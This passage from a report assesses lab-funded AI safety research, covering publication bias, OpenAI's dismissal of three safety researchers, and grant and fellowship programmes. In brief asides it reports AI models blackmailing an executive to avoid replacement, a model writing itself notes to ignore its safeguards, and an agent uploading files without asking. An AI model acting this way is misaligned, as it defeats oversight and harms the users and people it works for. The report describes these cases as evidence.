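Labs do publish findings that make their products look bad. In June 2025, Anthropic reported on an experiment in which AI models managed the email of a fictional company. In one version, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4, tried to blackmail him in 96% of the runs. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave the model few other options, and said it had not seen such behaviour in real use.

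OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models in 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* describes two of them. An unreleased model wrote instructions into its own notes to ignore its usual safeguards, and an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user. OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within the limits users had set.

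These publications are evidence against the claim that labs hide everything damaging, but they did the labs less harm than it might appear. Anthropic tested competitors' models in the blackmail experiment and found similar behaviour, so the result did not reflect badly on Claude alone. Anthropic also presents itself as the careful company, and being open about problems supports that reputation. OpenAI published its six reports when its agents' attack on Hugging Face was already under scrutiny.

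The number of damaging studies a lab publishes cannot show how many it has withheld. Suppose one lab runs 80 safety studies, ten of which reveal serious faults, and publishes them all. Another lab runs 100 studies, 30 of which reveal serious faults, and publishes the 70 reassuring studies and ten of the damaging ones. Both labs have published 80 studies, ten of them damaging, so an outsider cannot tell which lab withheld two-thirds of its damaging studies.

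To tell them apart, an outsider would need a list of the studies that each lab had started. The foundation could get one for the work it funds by requiring the lab to register each test before running it. The foundation's accountant could later check that every registered test had led to a published report, without needing to understand the results. But the lab could still run a private trial first and register only the tests it expected to pass, so an evaluator with inside access would have to look for unregistered runs.

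Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI. He also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune, and in his published remarks Kokotajlo did not name a blocked paper that an outsider could look into.

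Labs can also publish less for reasons unrelated to embarrassment. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, and they cite reporting that it may have held back research to protect itself from competitors. Microsoft and several of the universities also published fewer papers, so part of the fall may have had a wider cause. If a lab withholds safety results for commercial reasons, nobody else can use them.

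### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders also learn about a lab's problems by talking to its employees, and three dismissals at OpenAI around the beginning of October 2026 raised doubts about how freely such conversations can happen. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, had backed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

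OpenAI first said that the three had violated company procedures in handling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

Korbak gave a different account in a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI said it fired him because of how he communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni was told on his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had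 leaked intellectual property, which he denied doing.

On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said they had coordinated with board members and senior executives when dealing with outsiders. They also denied being the source of a press report about OpenAI's newer, harder-to-monitor model designs. They wrote that Wang had once clicked on a sensitive email by accident and had told an executive. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon it.

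OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". In the full statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it encourages critical debate. It agreed with the letter's point about keeping models open to monitoring, but did not explain the further breach. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) does not give a more specific reason either.

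Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. A company may have good reasons to keep an employment case private, and it may dismiss people who did mishandle its secrets. The former employees have their reputations to defend, and OpenAI was under investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Neither side claims that OpenAI stopped the three from publishing a study. OpenAI has published research on monitoring its models, the subject Korbak thinks he lost his job over.

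Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak to outsiders and worried about their personal phones being searched for messages to outsiders, CNBC (2026) reported. A funder's contract with the lab could protect the right to publish, but it would not make employees willing to talk.

### How far the evidence reaches AI safety

The best direct evidence concerns labs' influence on which questions researchers ask. Two separate counts of published papers found subjects that labs rarely study, including some that commercial incentives would lead them to neglect. The counts do not prove that money caused the gaps, because the labs' beliefs and access to data could explain some of them. A funder can pay someone else to study a neglected subject without first settling the cause.

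The claim that lab money biases AI safety results is mostly inferred from medicine. The inference is reasonable because labs, like drug companies, often choose their own tests and hold their own data. But nobody knows how large the effect is in AI safety, and a funder who marked down every lab finding by the 27% from drug trials would be guessing. AI tests can also be easier to repeat than drug trials. If a lab publishes its test and customers can use the model, a university can check the result in days.

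A better comparison may soon be possible at Anthropic. According to CNBC, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture for evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, because it considers the work urgent, although it thinks pooled or government money should fund such work in the long run. A METR team has since started work at Anthropic with METR's own funding. If both teams examined the same safeguards and the team Anthropic pays kept finding fewer faults, that would be direct evidence of bias, though differences in skill and access could also explain it.

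The evidence that labs suppress finished results consists of former employees' testimony and a plausible motive. This claim is the hardest to test, because outsiders cannot count results that a lab has successfully hidden. The foundation should not assume that a lab has hidden its failures, but it also has no reason to take a lab's silence about a danger as a sign that the danger is small.

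## What lab-run grant programmes have produced

Labs have been choosing and paying outside safety researchers since 2023, so the foundation can judge them as grant-makers by who received money in each programme and what those grants produced.

### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

In late 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* lists grants of $100,000 to $2 million for university labs, nonprofits and individuals. It also lists a one-year fellowship for graduate students worth $150,000, half of it for computing power and other research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

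OpenAI welcomed many kinds of project in its call for proposals but named the topics it most wanted. One was how a strong model behaves when it learns from a weaker supervisor, as a superhuman system would if people trained it. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, helped write the call.

Tax records show where about half the money went. Kindora, a website that helps nonprofits find grants, lists 14 payments from OpenAI's nonprofit for superalignment research, totalling $4.93 million. Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, got $950,000 each. Half of the payments were for $200,000 or less. Thirteen of the 14 went to academic institutions, and the other, for $250,000, went to EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group.

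These payments almost certainly date from 2024, although Kindora lists them under 2025. Together with the other grants Kindora lists for 2025, they add up to $7,610,333, exactly the total in OpenAI's tax filing for 2024. Observer also dates the Berkeley grant to 2024.

The other $5 million may well have reached researchers too. Schmidt could have paid his share directly, and the nonprofit's list includes only organisations. Two of the 14 payments, to Cornell University and the University of Pennsylvania, were for exactly $150,000 each, so they may have been student fellowships.

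It is much harder to find out what the grants produced. The tax records list a recipient, an amount and a purpose for each grant, but no researcher or paper. OpenAI did not say in its call whether recipients had to publish. A funder would have to search the recipients' papers for acknowledgements of OpenAI's support.

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, before researchers on one-year grants paid that year could have finished their work. They could still publish, but the group inside OpenAI that had asked for the work no longer existed. This weakens one of the main arguments for lab funding, that a lab can put useful results straight into practice.

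### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund began in October 2023. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit consultancy that also worked on climate and public health, initially administered the money as an intermediary between the labs and the researchers. OpenAI paid the institute $1 million for the fund in 2024.

For its first round, in April 2024, the fund invited researchers to develop new ways of testing models. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* promised that the results would be public and limited the grants to research on models that companies had already deployed. Outsiders could therefore do the work without special access, but the fund excluded research on unreleased models, where a lab has most to offer.

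The fund asked for more proposals in late 2024, and in December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 recipients of grants totalling more than $5 million, an average of about $460,000 each. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that pursue hidden goals, and the University of Toronto is studying how groups of AI agents punish bad behaviour. Delaney and colleagues had found no lab papers on interactions between AI systems, so in this case the labs' money did fund work on a neglected topic.

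Two of the other recipients, SecureBio and Faculty, now evaluate Anthropic's safety work. Receiving a grant doesn't show that either is biased, but it leaves funders with fewer evaluators that, like METR by its own account, have never taken lab money.

The Meridian Institute closed partway through the second round. In its closure notice, Meridian (2025) blamed a shrinking pipeline of work and a poor funding environment for American nonprofits. It planned to dismiss most of its staff and finish closing by the end of September. The Forum then took over the fund.

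The labs do not seem to have sought this change, and there is no sign that it affected which projects were funded. But a donor who gave because the administrator was independent now had money in a fund run by an industry body. A donor could avoid this by requiring the fund to appoint another independent administrator, or return unspent money, if the first one closes. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* reserves the remaining money for "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent problems.

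### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic pays and trains its grantees through a fellowship programme, which it announced in December 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. Fellows would work with its researchers for six months without becoming employees, and each was expected to produce a paper as first or joint first author. More than 200 fellows have since taken part, and a fellowship now lasts four months.

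In its job posting for the mid-2026 groups, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing power. Four months on those terms cost

$3,850 × 17.3 weeks + $15,000 × 4 months ≈ $127,000

for each fellow, before the cost of offices, benefits and mentors' time. At that price, $10 million would pay for about 79 fellowships.

Anthropic selects the fellows. Its mentors propose projects that fit the company's research priorities, and the fellows choose among these and help shape them. The fellows mostly use open-source models and public services, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, so Anthropic mainly contributes money and supervision rather than access to secret models.

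Some of the resulting research is important. In July 2025, fellows including Alex Cloud and Minh Le published a study of "subliminal learning". A "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Misalignment spread in the same way, even when the data was strictly filtered, but only if both models started from the same base model. A company that trains a new model on an older model's output could therefore pass on a fault that nobody can see in the data.

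Fellows also worked on the auditing tool Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. A second version followed in January 2026, with 70 new test scenarios and better ways to keep a model from detecting that it is being tested. Meridian Labs (not the Meridian Institute) took over Petri in May 2026. Other fellows published a tool that partly traces the internal steps a model takes before it answers, and outsiders can now use it on the models it supports.

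The programme has also produced findings that make Anthropic look bad. Fellows worked on a 16-model experiment in which Claude and rival models resorted to blackmail. Anthropic now lists "model organisms" (models deliberately built with flaws) among the fellows' research areas, although Delaney and colleagues had not expected labs to become much more interested in them.

One of Anthropic's examples is less convincing because the work appears to predate the fellowship programme. Anthropic credits a fellow with a method that uses only a few examples of attacks to block whole classes of jailbreaks, and says it became a key part of the safeguards on its more capable models. This would be the clearest case of a fellow's research reaching a product, but the method seems to be one that Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists under November 2024, the month before Anthropic announced the programme.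 It probably came out of the dozen or so earlier projects with outsiders that encouraged Anthropic to start the fellowship.

Anthropic's figures for published work have changed too. In the mid-2026 job posting, it said that over 80% of previous fellows had produced papers. The University of Chicago's notice gives that figure for only "one of our earlier cohorts". Anthropic now says that over 65% of all fellows have published. The drop may be because recent fellows have had less time to publish, but a funder should ask which fellows a percentage covers.

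Anthropic's fellowship now covers more than safety. USC Viterbi (2026) lists five tracks for January 2027, including reinforcement learning and making machine-learning systems run better. Work in either area can help a company build more capable models. Anthropic runs separate fellowships for scientists and for scholars in fields such as philosophy and law. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* reports that datasets from the first group of scientists now inform Claude's training.

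Those fellowships pay $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, compared with about $67,000 for a safety fellow under the mid-2026 terms. The scientists need a doctorate and professional experience, so the gap doesn't prove that Anthropic values them more. A donor to "Anthropic's fellowships" would still need to name the safety track in the contract.

### Grants paid in credits

Some labs pay researchers partly in credits for the labs' own products. In 2026, OpenAI chose 14 research and pilot projects from more than 400 proposals and offered them a total of $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits, according to The Korea Times. An equal split would give each project about $71,000 in cash and up to the same amount in credits.

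Perhaps few of these projects count as safety research, since the programme covers economic opportunity and the use of AI in public policy as well as AI safety. Yonsei University in Seoul, for example, will use AI to assess how well South Korea's parliament oversees the government. OpenAI expects results in 2027.

Thinking Machines Lab, which released the open-weight model Inkling, offers grants only as credits for Tinker, its paid service for fine-tuning models (giving an existing model further training). It offers up to $50,000 of credits for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

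A credit is usually worth less to a researcher than the same amount of cash. Suppose a team had planned to spend $10,000 on Tinker and then receives $50,000 in credits. It saves $10,000 and can run another $40,000 worth of experiments, but it would not have paid full price for those. It also cannot spend the credits on salaries or another company's service. The grant may also cost the company much less than $50,000. If the company spends 40 cents to supply a dollar's worth of computing, the credits cost it $20,000, or less if the team does not use them all.

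Credits also affect what researchers study. A team with OpenAI credits can test OpenAI's models for free but must pay to test Claude, so it has a reason to leave Claude out even when the comparison would be useful. Its students learn OpenAI's tools and write code for them, and may become customers later. If OpenAI withdraws a model, nobody else can repeat the experiment. The team may also want more credits next year, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

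None of this matters much when the funder's own product is the right thing to study, as in a search for faults in OpenAI's models. Thinking Machines Lab also suggests some topics that could embarrass it, such as the greatest harm an open-weight model could do after its release, and says negative results on lasting safeguards would be useful.

The foundation could reduce the problem by adding a small cash grant to a project that a lab supports with credits. For example, $10,000 might let the team repeat its main experiment on a rival's model to test whether the result holds for more than one company's product.

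### Comparison with MATS

MATS is a training programme similar to Anthropic's fellowship, but it does not belong to a lab. MATS says its more than 630 researchers have helped write over 215 papers, which have been cited more than 17,000 times. Some of these researchers founded Apollo Research.

| Programme | Who chose the recipients | Awards or places | Results reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | OpenAI | 14 in tax records | None in tax records |
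| AI Safety Fund, second round | The fund's administrators | 11, from over 100 proposals | None in the announcement |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Anthropic | Over 200 fellows | Over 65% of fellows have published |
| OpenAI's policy projects | OpenAI | 14, from over 400 proposals | Due in 2027 |
| MATS | MATS | Over 630 researchers | Over 215 papers |

The publication figures for Anthropic's fellows and MATS are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts fellows who have published, while MATS counts papers. Dividing MATS's 215 papers by its 630 researchers gives 34%, about half Anthropic's figure, but a paper can have more than one MATS author. If every paper had two and no researcher worked on more than one paper, 430 researchers would have published, or 68%, slightly more than Anthropic's figure. MATS also gives no cost per researcher with these counts, so they cannot show which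 programme produces more for the same money.

MATS also offers residencies of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers. According to *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, MATS will take up to 30 residents a year, with no fixed limit on computing power. Residents keep control of their research direction, whereas Anthropic's fellows start from a mentor's idea. The first residents from the current call will begin in early 2027, so nobody can yet compare the two programmes' results.

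A possible comparison for the larger grants is the $40 million call for proposals that Coefficient Giving made in 2025, when it was called Open Philanthropy. Its public list of AI grants gives each recipient and amount, such as $1,557,000 for the operating expenses of Timaeus, a research group. An outsider can follow that money more easily than the AI Safety Fund's, since the Forum's announcement of 11 recipients gives only a total. But a funder can't judge the quality of the research from the size of a grant.

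### Why these figures cannot rank the programmes

Better-paid programmes can look more effective because they attract stronger applicants, who were more likely to do well anyway. Suppose 60% of the people accepted by a better-paid programme would have published without it, compared with 35% at a lower-paid one. If each programme raises its publication rate by five percentage points, the rates will be 65% and 40%, even though both programmes made the same difference.

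Every count of published work in the table also comes from the organisation that ran the programme. These organisations want more applicants and donors, and they choose which papers to name and what counts as a result. Anthropic's jailbreak example shows how easily a programme's list of successes can include earlier work.

Citation counts are a poor measure of how much research improves safety. A surprising result such as subliminal learning may get hundreds of citations from people who never change how they train a model. A lab could also adopt a dull but effective safeguard without anyone citing it. Older papers have had more time to collect citations. This favours MATS, which had already trained the founders of Apollo Research by 2023.

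Anthropic says that over 35% of past fellows later joined it to work full-time on safety. At $127,000 a fellowship, it spends at most about $360,000 for each person it hires, and also gets four months of research from everybody else. A safety researcher at a big lab costs roughly $600,000 a year by the estimate from January 2025, so this could be a reasonable recruitment expense. Anthropic therefore has a good reason to fund the programme itself, and a donor's $10 million might add very few fellows.

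Whether those jobs help the field depends on what the fellows would have done otherwise. A physicist who moves into AI safety because of the fellowship adds to the field. If Anthropic hires somebody who was about to join an independent group, that group loses a researcher to the lab. Anthropic says it has also helped many fellows to work on safety at other organisations, but gives no number.

### A better test

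Wallsten supported choosing some grants at random to see what difference they made, and a training programme could do the same with its applicants. Suppose it has ranked 400 people. It accepts the top 40 as usual and rejects those who are clearly not ready. The 80 ranked just below the top 40 are hard to tell apart, so it accepts 40 of them at random and rejects the other 40. Two years later, researchers compare the 40 accepted at random with the 40 rejected at random.

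The comparison should include people who published nothing and count what rejected applicants achieved elsewhere. If most rejected applicants found another way to do the same research, the programme added little. The result would apply only to applicants near the cut-off, but those are the people an extra grant from the foundation would fund.

Reviewers would judge each person's best piece of work without knowing who had got a place on the programme. The organisers would remove names, employers and acknowledgements, and ask each reviewer to guess whether the author had got a place. If the guesses were right much more than half the time, the reviewers' scores might reflect their opinion of the programme. Other outcomes need less judgement, such as whether another team has repeated the finding or whether a developer or government institute uses the method.

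One round would be too small. If about half of each group succeeded, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/40 + 1/40)) ≈ 11 percentage points

so even a gap of 20 points could be chance. Five rounds would put 200 people in each group and reduce the error to five points. Anthropic and MATS both take several groups a year, so this might take about two years of admissions, plus the wait for results.

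The programme would already be paying for the places, and the foundation could afford the reviews. If three reviewers each spent four hours on each of the 400 people, the reviews would cost $720,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid experienced safety researchers.

This test would show what one programme adds, but not whether a lab or an independent organisation makes the better host. To compare hosts, Anthropic and MATS would have to find applicants they both wanted, offer them the same pay and computing budget, and assign them to one or the other at random. Many applicants would refuse, and the two organisations compete for the same people. Funding 80 places at $127,000 each would also use up the foundation's entire budget and still give only a rough answer.

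If a programme will not select any applicants by lottery, researchers can compare those just above its cut-off with those just below, as Bronzini and Iachini did with Italian firms. The programme only has to keep every applicant's score and get permission to contact rejected applicants later. A funder could make both conditions of its grant.
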